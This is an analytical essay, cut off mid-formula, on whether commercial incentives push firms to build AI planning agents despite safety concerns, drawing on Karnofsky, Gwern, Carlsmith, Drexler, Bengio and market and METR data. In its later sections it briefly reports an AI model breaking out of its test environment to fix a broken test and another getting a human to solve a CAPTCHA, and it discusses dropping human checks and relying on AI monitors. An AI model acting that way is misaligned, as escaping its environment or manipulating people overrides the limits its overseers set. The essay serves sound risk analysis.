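# Economic incentives and the development of AI planning systems despite safety concerns

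## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An AI planning system works out a series of steps toward a goal and then carries them out. Many people who study the risks of AI think such systems are worth far more to buyers than systems that only answer questions. They conclude that companies will build planning systems and keep making them stronger, whatever the safety concerns. This matters because many of the concerns come from the same ability to act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey by Staufer, Feng and colleagues of AI products that take actions, notes that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on what it wrote, whereas an AI that takes actions can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website.

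### Planners, tools and agents

A planning system, or planner, is an AI system that uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that lead to a set goal. Tool AI supplies answers, predictions or designs and leaves people to choose and carry out the actions. For example, travel software that lists trains and prices from London to Milan is tool AI, because the traveller chooses the trains and buys the tickets. A planner could take the instruction "be in Milan by noon on Thursday for under 250 euros", choose and pay for the trains, and book a replacement while the traveller slept if the railway cancelled the Paris connection.

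Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also uses planning a trip as the main example of what he calls agentic planning. The planner has some representation of which actions cause which outcomes (if the 14:05 leaves late, the traveller will miss the last connection), and it chooses actions by how well the predicted outcomes serve its goal. A thermostat does not plan in this sense, and neither does a language model that merely writes an excellent business plan on request, because it does not choose its words to make the business succeed. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, does plan, but it models only the Go board.

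Companies sell planners as "agents", meaning products that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, quotes a broader definition from an international standard, under which an agent is any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, a definition that a thermostat nearly meets.

In practice, the difference between a tool and a planner is one of degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four properties that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it, it affects the world with no person in between, it behaves as though it had a measurable objective, and its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time. In the paper's example of a literature review, a researcher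 with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and writes the summary, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not consider a factory robot agentic, even if it runs for weeks without an operator, because it affects only the product in front of it.

Systems that can plan differ in goal-realising capability, which is how reliably they bring about the outcomes they were set across varied and unfamiliar circumstances. An AI travel agent that can cope with a rail strike, an expired card and an unfamiliar website has much more of this capability than one that can only manage an ordinary booking. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a rough measure, the length of the plans a system can reliably complete, judged by the effort they would typically take a human. This measure reflects how well a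 system sustains long tasks better than how well it handles unfamiliar circumstances, but it gives researchers a quantity they can track.

Carlsmith worries about a stronger class of systems, which he calls APS systems. These combine planning with advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and with strategic awareness, meaning they understand what gaining or losing power would bring. A booking agent need not be anything like this. Since most commercial evidence is about ordinary agents and most of the alarm is about APS systems, arguments that move from one to the other need scrutiny.

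### Four steps that can come apart

The claim that economic incentives will produce planners despite safety concerns runs through four steps:

1. Planning ability is commercially valuable.
2. Firms therefore build planners.
3. Safety concerns do not stop the planners or much delay them.
4. The planners are less safe than they would otherwise have been.

Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. In his example, if people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is from flammable wood, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would pay as much for fireproof ones. An economic incentive is thus any commercial reason to build a system, including that it is the cheapest way to get something else that buyers want. So the first two steps of the argument could hold even if no customer had ever asked for an AI that plans.

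The claims about feasibility and incentive could also fail separately. Planning ability might be very valuable while the technology stays too unreliable to sell, as with a travel program that strands one customer in ten. Or other systems might meet the same needs. Carlsmith grants that many tasks, such as translation, do not seem to need planning, and that specialised systems may often work better. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes doubts that powerful planners are feasible from financial and political objections to the incentive for building them.

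Firms might build planners but keep them in the laboratory because of safety concerns, so Chan and colleagues distinguish development from deployment. In the drug industry, by comparison, being first with a new medicine pays and companies compete hard to be first. Yet Carlsmith observes no race to the bottom on safety there, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have set a high enough minimum standard.

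Planners could also arrive on schedule without being less safe. Some safety work is profitable, because an assistant that misunderstands instructions or cheats at its task is hard to sell. The problem is the safety work that isn't profitable. A safety cost is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a speed cap on self-driving cars. A race is competition in which being first, or ahead, is worth much more than being second, so time is the hardest of these to give up. It is open to dispute whether AI development is such a race. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers in many industries do better than pioneers, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to become clear.

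The word "otherwise" also needs a baseline. Askell and colleagues compare companies under competition with the same companies without it. Another baseline is the level of safety that would be best for society. A planning system could be as safe as a company without competitors would have made it and still be less safe than would be best for society.

### Likely, inevitable, sooner, less safe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, puts the claim very strongly, attributing the shift from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". Chan and colleagues start from similar incentives but judge only that more agentic systems have become more likely. They answer the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts, by arguing that one can campaign to ban some uses of agents while preparing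 for the harms in case the campaign fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues likewise write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, that AI's trajectory "is not fixed" and depends on choices still to come.

A single case in which people could have built a profitable planner, chose not to, and held to that choice would refute the claim that such systems are inevitable, but would only weaken the claim that they are likely. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Carlsmith quotes, makes the commercial case bluntly, arguing that people do not want good directions from Google Maps but want to be at their destination without driving. Yet even he allows that regulation and fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He says only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Drivers are always under some pressure to speed, and speed limits still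 slow them down. Inevitability is also easier to believe over the long run, since competition may make it nearly certain that some firm will build a given planner within a few decades but leave it very uncertain what any particular firm will do this year.

The claim could mean that incentives lead firms to build planning systems they otherwise wouldn't build, to build them sooner, or to build them on the same schedule but with fewer safeguards. Evidence for one of these effects does little to support the other two.

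Firms already build planners of today's strength. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025, and the developers of seven advertised the ability to fill in forms, place orders and make bookings. The London-to-Milan program is more or less a product already. It is still unclear how strong planners will become, how fast, and with what safeguards.

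The strength of AI planning systems depends on a few companies, because nearly all the agents in the index run on three families of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems in repeated rounds, complicates the question of speed, because a planner good enough to do AI research could help produce its successor sooner. Safeguards differ between products. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's approval at checkout, while Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, continues without asking once the user has started it. These products had overlapping uses and were on the same market in the same year, so competition had evidently not pushed every developer down to one level of protection, at least by then.

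### How a safety concern reaches a commercial decision

A safety concern changes what a profit-seeking company does only if it changes what the company expects to earn or lose. This can happen in four main ways.

Buyers' preferences are the most immediate incentive. If a booking agent keeps buying the wrong tickets, customers leave, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it. This only works if buyers can judge the danger. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, and compare complex AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. The agent index supports this doubt. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Buyers must also be the ones who are harmed, and often they are not. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake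 fault, which could kill a pedestrian as easily as the driver. Harm to the pedestrian is an externality, a harm (or benefit) that falls on people other than those who chose the action, and customers will not reliably pay to prevent it.

Legal liability can make the company pay for the harm, but only after the event and only if a court can connect the harm to someone's decision. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can do this for AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility. Planners make the tracing harder. *How to Count AIs* stresses that they already take actions that no human conceived or authorised. When a business builds its own agent on a platform such as HubSpot's, the platform's provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot look inside the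 model. The law still has some force, however. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

Developers may also hold back because a disaster would harm them personally, an incentive that most industries hardly have. An executive who believes that a planner might cause a catastrophe has this reason to withhold it even without pressure from customers or courts. Carlsmith contrasts this with carbon emissions, where the personal harm to the emitter is small and slow to arrive. He also explains why the restraint may be weak. Any single release may add very little risk, so each developer can reasonably feel safe in going ahead while the total risk climbs. For example, if a hundred independent releases each carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the combined chance would be nearly one in ten. People have also knowingly risked their lives for power,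 glory and scientific discovery.

Government rules can bind every firm at once, so no firm has to fear losing the market to a rival by being cautious. They can require tests before release or ban a use. They can also impose pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Bengio and colleagues describe two weaknesses. Major laws take years to write and put into force, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and firms can move to countries with looser rules.

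These channels leave out conscience. Carlsmith lists altruism among the reasons to hold a system back, and Askell and colleagues say they do not believe companies care only about profit; they analyse the profit-only company as a worst case. Leaving conscience out makes sense for a claim about economic incentives, but a company could then depart from the prediction simply because the people in it did not want to hurt anyone.

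### What would count as evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four steps, and each has its own way of going against the claim.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual analysis | Why a task would need or reward planning | Tool AI with a person in charge does the same tasks as well and as cheaply |
| Market data | What buyers pay for | Buyers keep choosing tools when capable agents cost no more |
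| Economic models | Under which assumptions rivals cut back on safety | Realistic assumptions lead rivals to spend more on safety |
| Laboratory experiments | How people choose when risk buys them a lead | Players stay cautious even when caution loses them the prize |
| Conduct of companies and governments | What happened when safety and profit collided | Firms accept long, costly delays for safety, or governments impose them |
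| Technological history | How often societies have held back a valuable technology | Restraint proves common and lasting for technologies as lucrative and as easy to copy as AI |
| Forecasts | What informed people expect, and how far they agree | Forecasters with good records expect safety concerns to cause long delays |

The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct of these, but it is easy to misread. A firm that postpones a planner "for safety" may be short of computing power or may not have a working product yet. A survey of what is on the market will also undercount restraint, because a product that a company quietly dropped as too dangerous leaves no sales figures and often no announcement. The best test is a case in which a planner worked and buyers wanted it, but the developer or a government held it back for safety reasons. Researchers can then ask how long the delay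 lasted, what it cost, and whether a rival filled the gap.

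## The argument that planning ability is what makes AI valuable

The argument that planning ability makes AI commercially valuable began as a reply in a dispute about how to build AI safely. One side proposed that people should build AI tools and keep making the decisions themselves. The other side replied that tools would lose to agents in the market.

### The tool proposal and its first critics

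Karnofsky (2012) made the proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a small research charity for possible donors. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The institute was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent machine goals that people could accept, and Karnofsky objected that it assumed such a machine would have goals at all. His counterexample was Google Maps, which compares many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

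Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and he thought they could do the same with a very intelligent system. He therefore thought we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and wrote that such a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

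Under this proposal, the tool still does most of the planning, so the economic question is how much more a buyer will pay for a system that also chooses a plan and carries it out.

Karnofsky considered the objection that teams racing for power would build agents. He replied that a programmer who released an agent for that reason would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed and would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security against such people. That may be right about a power-hungry programmer, but it doesn't address a travel company whose customers want software to buy their tickets for them. The same piece also suggests a milder way that agents could arise. Karnofsky proposed that people review a tool's requests for data at first, and later skip the review at steps that had clearly worked. A company that did the same with purchases would eventually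 have an agent without having decided to build one.

In *Tools versus agents*, an early reply, Stuart Armstrong thought an agent would be much more useful than a tool for complex plans, particularly those involving research and experiments. The result of one experiment determines which experiment is worth running next. A tool would have to stop and report after each experiment, and someone would have to be there to read the report.

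Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up the proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). His tenth chapter sorts possible superintelligent systems into types, including oracles, which only answer questions, and tools, which are not designed to pursue goals. He doubted that the types would remain distinct. Katja Grace, summarising the chapter in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group, writes that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. Bostrom also seems to have assumed that a powerful tool would search through a huge number of possible solutions, and a strong enough search can find solutions that its users did not foresee and would not want. He suggested that an explicitly agent-like design could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent.

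Bostrom's doubt that tools are much safer than agents also matters commercially, although he was writing about danger rather than markets. A company that sells a tool instead of an agent gives up revenue for the sake of safety, and it gains little safety if the tool is nearly as dangerous.

In a second post, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, Grace defended tools against part of this worry. Suppose someone wants many paperclips. A tool that searches for the sentence most likely to result in paperclips may well pick a manipulative one. However, if a tool searches for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if somebody carried it out, a plan is not more likely to be chosen because it sounds attractive. The user might still overlook a nasty side effect, but the tool would not have picked the plan because it hid that effect. This seems right, so a careful designer can preserve some of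 a tool's safety advantage. But Grace also observed that tools keep a person involved in every action, and if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, there may be strong pressure to automate their part too.

### The price of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents under economic pressure because agents are better at both acting and learning.

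The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only make the decision twice as fast. In general, if the person takes up a share *h* of the total time, faster software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

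The gain from removing the person therefore grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI prepares insurance assessments and a clerk needs five minutes to check each one.

| Time the AI takes | Time the clerk takes | Total | Speed-up from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 5.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 0.55 minutes | 5 minutes | 5.55 minutes | 10 times |

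At first, dropping the check saves little time and probably isn't worth the extra mistakes. After a hundredfold improvement in the AI, dropping it makes the process ten times as fast, even though the clerk works as well as before. The insurer could instead hire more clerks to check assessments in parallel, and in many businesses the main burden of human checks is wages rather than delay. In high-frequency trading, extra staff would not help because each decision has to wait for its own check, so no firm could keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Gwern thinks this is why the trading firm Knight Capital could lose so much before anyone intervened when its software went wrong.

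People may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won, and the human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

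Chess suits the argument unusually well because every game ends in a result that shows who was right. A company that lets an AI choose its suppliers may wait years to learn whether the AI chose better than the purchasing manager would have, and may never be sure. Gwern's example from aviation both supports and weakens the argument. Human error now causes most airline accidents, and Gwern considers it unclear whether a pilot makes a flight safer on balance. Yet regulators still require pilots in the cockpit, which shows that pressure to remove people can last for decades without succeeding.

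Gwern argues that a system able to choose actions can also choose what to study, which lets it learn faster. An image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more photographs of cats, and a system that can request them will learn faster than one that learns from whatever examples it is given. In a simple case, an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of a thousand tests, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes about ten. In Gwern's notation, the number of examples needed falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. A practical example is AlphaGo, which reached professional strength at Go by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against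 itself.

Gwern also gives a very short proof that an agent can do whatever a tool can do. An agent can choose to only communicate, and then it is a tool.

Both points prove less than they seem to. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool but leaves out what each costs to build, insure and supervise. Gwern grants that it also assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The argument about learning uses "action" broadly, so that a network acts when it attends more to one part of a photograph than to another, or spends longer on a hard question. A system can do both and still leave every decision about the outside world to a person. AlphaGo's games against itself, for example, took place inside computers. The argument therefore gives developers a good reason to let systems make choices while they learn, but only a weak reason to let them act in the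 outside world, such as by buying train tickets. The essay's economic case for that depends mostly on the cost of keeping a person involved.

### Three routes to a planner

The most careful version of the argument is in the third section of Carlsmith's report. He assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate tasks such as research and strategy. He then gives three reasons to expect that they will use systems that plan and understand power, even though other designs might work.

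The first reason is that planning is useful. Launching a product or running a scientific experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, often in circumstances too new for much trial and error. Smaller jobs within these tasks, such as gathering information or dividing up a budget, require the same kind of choice. Strategic awareness is also useful, because an AI that helps run a business has to understand what other people want and which means of influence are available. Carlsmith thinks planning could help even a system that only supplies information, since it must decide which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

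The second route to planning systems depends on the available techniques. Most useful tasks may have little training data, so automating them one at a time would be slow and expensive. It might be cheaper to train one system that picks up new tasks quickly, and the best way to do that might be to train a planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adjust it to each job. A firm that wanted only an automated bookkeeper could end up with a planner because it was the cheapest option. Strategic awareness could also result from the techniques developers use. They teach models about the world from huge collections of internet text, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the models also learning about their own situation.

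Planning might also appear without anyone asking for it. If planning helps a system do its job, a developer who optimises the system hard enough may get internal planning as a by-product, even when the job is as unlike planning as predicting the next word of a text. The developer might not expect this and might be unable to detect it.

Carlsmith uses an analogy with flammable tables to explain why he counts all three as incentives. On the first route, buyers want the flammability itself. On the second, they want tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material. On the third, the carpenter has no use for flammability and may not know that the wood burns, but sells the tables because people pay for them. Reducing fires requires a different remedy for each route. A change in buyers' tastes would remove only the first incentive. A cheap fireproof material would remove the second, and proposals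 for AI that does not plan are attempts to supply an equivalent. The third requires a way to test whether the wood burns.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He writes that he would take substantial comfort from learning that APS systems were not uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done.

Chan and colleagues argue that more agentic systems should be cheaper to use, because a less agentic system by definition needs more human work, either to make decisions or to spell out the procedure. More agentic systems should often be more effective as well, because a system that isn't told how to reach its goal can search a larger set of solutions, including ones that no person would have found. Chan and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, which looked baffling at the time.

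Saving labour is the stronger of these reasons. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo could try out moves in simulation at almost no risk. In a business, a larger set of solutions also includes more ways to break the law or annoy customers, and somebody has to rule them out. The early commercial uses that Chan and colleagues list are consistent with this. Google used learning systems to control cooling in its data centres, Amazon used them in its supply chain, and YouTube and Spotify used them for recommendations. In each case, the company had many decisions to make and could measure the results.

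Some of the other forces that Chan and colleagues list have nothing to do with customers. Armies may fear that a rival will act faster than their own officers can decide, and scientists want the discovery and the prestige. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" even though he expected governments to use AI for terror. Laboratories might therefore build planning systems even without demand from customers.

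### The case for systems that do not plan

Much of the opposing case also comes from Carlsmith. Besides translation, he lists classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond to something as tasks that seem to need no planning, and perhaps most valuable tasks will turn out to be like this. Specialisation has been profitable in factories, and a highly specialised system may have little need to understand the wider world. Fear of systems that plan could also push investment towards other designs. Carlsmith adds a moral reason for avoiding systems that plan, which is that they might have interests that deserve concern, but companies may not heed it.

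Carlsmith also distrusts the common argument that an AI will have to plan to do a task because people plan when they do it. His impression is that claims of this form have a poor record. One might have expected the computer game StarCraft to demand high-level planning, yet when he wrote in 2021 it was unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays it with complex strategies, did any. Driving might have seemed to demand a broad understanding of the situation, but self-driving cars had little. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, presumably without understanding what winter is. This is a strong objection to concluding from reasoning alone that a task requires planning, but it has less force against someone who points to a planner that is already doing the task and selling well.

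*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the most developed alternative. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One service develops new services, so the collection can meet any new demand without containing a single system that does everything. Drexler's example of a safe service is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of the world but use it only to translate. In this picture, agents are one kind of product among many, and technical progress does not depend on them.

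Drexler disputes the economic argument. He argues that customers pay for services, so a general-purpose agent offers no compelling value beyond what the services already provide. He also disputes that people must slow everything down. They can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, and their oversight adds value in design work because a design is meant to suit the people who will use it. He also thinks competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

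According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler still assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous self-improving general agent, if only for fun, and hopes that by then people will have a strong collection of services to defend themselves with. His disagreement with Gwern is therefore about whether general agents will be central to the economy. He disagrees even less with Carlsmith, who notes that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or pursue goals without limit, while his own argument doesn't require agents to do either. For example, a program that gets one traveller to Milan by noon and then stops would count as a planner under Carlsmith's definition and could also be one of Drexler's services.

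The agent index by Staufer and colleagues offers mixed evidence on whether Drexler's services describe the industry well. The agents depend heavily on three families of general-purpose models, which one would not expect if many separate specialised systems were the cheapest way to build AI. But the products are often limited in scope. Two companies can build a shopping assistant and a coding assistant on the same model, and Drexler can reasonably call each a service.

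*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to Karnofsky's tool. Its "Scientist AI" would learn to explain what it observes, whereas current systems learn to imitate or please people. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. A researcher who asked whether a drug would shrink a certain tumour would get a probability and an explanation, and could ask why each step of the explanation held. The system could also help design experiments, because researchers could use the rival theories and their probabilities to identify which observations would distinguish between them.

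A pure predictor can still influence the world. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and extra computation should bring its probabilities closer to the correct ones. They see evidence of the opposite in current systems, where more training can make a model more prone to deception.

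Scientist AI has a limited market as a rival to agents. Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency, and one of the three uses they foresee depends on agents, because Scientist AI would serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The other two uses, helping human scientists and helping to build more intelligent AI safely, do compete with agents. A drug company might well prefer a system that gives honest probabilities to one that runs experiments on its own, particularly in fields where experiments take months and waiting an extra day for a person to approve the next one makes little difference.

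A better tool also makes it easier to build an agent. Karnofsky pointed out that a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to display. The reverse is just as easy. If a system reliably predicted the outcome of any action, a short program could use it to forecast the outcomes of a thousand actions and carry out the one with the best forecast. Chan and colleagues describe a crude case from 2023, AutoGPT, which strings together requests to the language model GPT-4 to pursue a goal on the user's computer. Whether a Scientist AI stayed a tool would therefore depend on its owners as well as its design.

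### A chief executive in four parts

Carlsmith's best example shows how tools can add up to a planner. Suppose a bicycle maker wants to automate the long-term planning that its chief executive does, and buys four programs for the purpose:

1. A generator proposes plans, such as opening a factory in Portugal or giving up children's bicycles.
2. A forecaster predicts what each plan would do to the company's long-term earnings.
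3. A judge predicts whether a panel of people would consider the plan legal and ethical.
4. A dispatcher breaks the winning plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems, which lease the building and order the steel.

None of the programs needs to plan in Carlsmith's sense. The generator only writes plans down, the forecaster and the judge answer questions, and the dispatcher divides up whatever it receives. The combination does plan, as the company intended, because the forecaster supplies the model of the world, long-term earnings supply the goal, and the dispatcher starts carrying out the chosen plan. If the forecaster has learned that companies earn more when they control their suppliers or have friends in government, the combination will also favour plans that gain power, although no single program has power as its goal.

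People can step in at several points in this arrangement. A real panel could replace the judge, the directors could vote on the winning plan before the dispatcher receives it, and an employee could approve every payment above a certain sum. The panel may be the most valuable of these checks. If the generator proposes a million plans, the judge will wrongly pass some of the illegal ones, and since breaking the law is often profitable, those plans will tend to rank near the top of the forecaster's list. Carlsmith adds that, in any of these checks, a person who does not meaningfully constrain what the system does might as well be another program. Directors who approve every plan because they cannot follow the forecasts provide no protection.

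Carlsmith expects efficiency to push people out as AI becomes faster and more sophisticated, while Drexler thinks competition will leave them in charge of strategy. In the bicycle maker's case, each may be right about a different level of the company. If the factory takes two years to open, a board that spends a week on the decision delays it by about one per cent, which won't let a competitor overtake the company. But suppose the dispatcher's work involves 10,000 orders, payments and messages, and an employee takes ten minutes to approve each one. That comes to nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. The company will be tempted to drop these approvals long before it considers abolishing the board.

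This would leave people in command of the company's direction but with little knowledge of how their decisions are carried out, which is where a good deal of harm happens. The directors could vote for cheaper steel, for example, and never see the message that offered an official a bribe. Drexler would presumably reply that other AI systems can monitor the messages. That may work, but the arrangement's safety would then depend on the monitors as much as on the board.

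The board could eventually lose its role too. Shareholders would have little reason to remove the directors for the sake of speed, but they might do so to get better decisions. If the forecaster outperformed the directors for ten years, shareholders would start to ask how much money the directors' vetoes were costing them, much as human moves became a liability in advanced chess. The change would be slower than in chess because it takes years to learn whether a factory was a good investment, though competition between companies could speed this up.

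### Which premises the argument needs

The argument that firms will build planners needs only two assumptions. The first is that some valuable tasks consist of many steps that depend on one another, and the second is that for some of those tasks buyers prefer the finished result to good advice. The argument does not require most tasks to need planning, nor does it depend on Gwern's claim that agents learn better. It is also compatible with the division into modules, because a planner can be made of four tools.

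AI agents are already on the market, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents meant to handle almost any task a person can do. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that this focus makes business sense and that users want it. Karnofsky's default picture of advanced AI as a tool has therefore failed as a forecast, but tools may still be safer than agents, since the sale of agents doesn't show otherwise.

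Carlsmith's second route has also held up well. The same general models power both chatbots and agents, so a developer who has one can try it on a new task without building a planner from scratch. The evidence is thinner for his third route, in which planning arises in systems built for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and another model that worked out how to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. These models found means that nobody had suggested, but they were working on tasks that people had given them, so the incidents are weak evidence for the third route.

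The conclusion that firms will build APS systems and keep strengthening them needs further premises. One is that planning keeps gaining value as plans become longer and affect more of the world. A good market for booking agents does not establish this, and Carlsmith's warning about guessing what a task requires applies fully here. A second premise is that systems without human checks outcompete systems with them, which looks likely for small, fast decisions and doubtful for large, slow ones. Strategic awareness may not need any demand. If models pick it up from the text they learn from, buyers will get it whether or not they have a use for it.

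An analysis of tasks cannot settle how large the incentive is. Checking an agent's work takes time and wages, but an unchecked agent makes mistakes that someone has to pay for. Buyers weigh checking against mistakes when they choose between a tool and an agent, and their choices can be seen in what they buy and how much they let the system do alone.

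## What the AI market shows about demand for planning

Customers now spend enough on AI to show what they want from it. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public. It reported revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue for all of 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). OpenAI is still private, but *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimated in July that the two companies' combined revenue was running at about $100 billion a year.

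Anthropic's revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only about 47% from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. If the lower rate continued, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

### Whether the money follows planning

Anthropic's total revenue doesn't separate demand for planning from demand for general capability. The company charges mainly by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The same model can draft a letter or spend an afternoon repairing a program, and an improved model usually does both better. Finding out whether buyers want planning in particular requires narrower figures.

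One of these is the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth and says its sales had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was at an annual rate of about $19 billion, so Claude Code brought in roughly an eighth of it. Agents' share was probably larger, because many businesses pay for the model directly and build their own agents on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, which covers both agents and chat.

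Spending per person differs much more. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's business subscription who does not write code, according to the company's IPO filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the average developer's use of Claude Code cost $856 in April 2026, more than eleven times as much. An agent reads files, runs the program, sees what broke and tries again, and the customer pays for every step. That company was unusually keen on AI and set no spending limits, so the gap is probably smaller elsewhere. But it kept paying after the monthly cost per developer had risen twentyfold in nine months.

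Prices are a third sign of demand for planning. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at about two and a half times the promotional price of its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) rates the two models about equal in general ability, with clear gains for Astra in cybersecurity and in operating a computer. On a test of computer tasks, Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for Sol. OpenAI evidently expected customers to pay much more for a model that was better mainly at taking actions. The price difference is the nearest thing to a price for planning ability, though list prices don't show how many people paid them. By November OpenAI was selling the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for a fifth less.

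Investors could in principle be creating this demand by subsidizing AI. Something like this was happening in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic's computing costs were 201% of its revenue. A year later they had fallen to 55% of revenue, and the company's operating loss for the half-year was down to $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). By then, customers were paying for most of what they used. Investment is weaker evidence of demand than customer spending because it depends on what companies expect customers to want. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing over the coming decade without knowing how much its customers will use.

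### How long a task agents can finish

The usual measure of planning ability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people, mostly software engineers and specialists in machine learning or cybersecurity, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

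A simple form of such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

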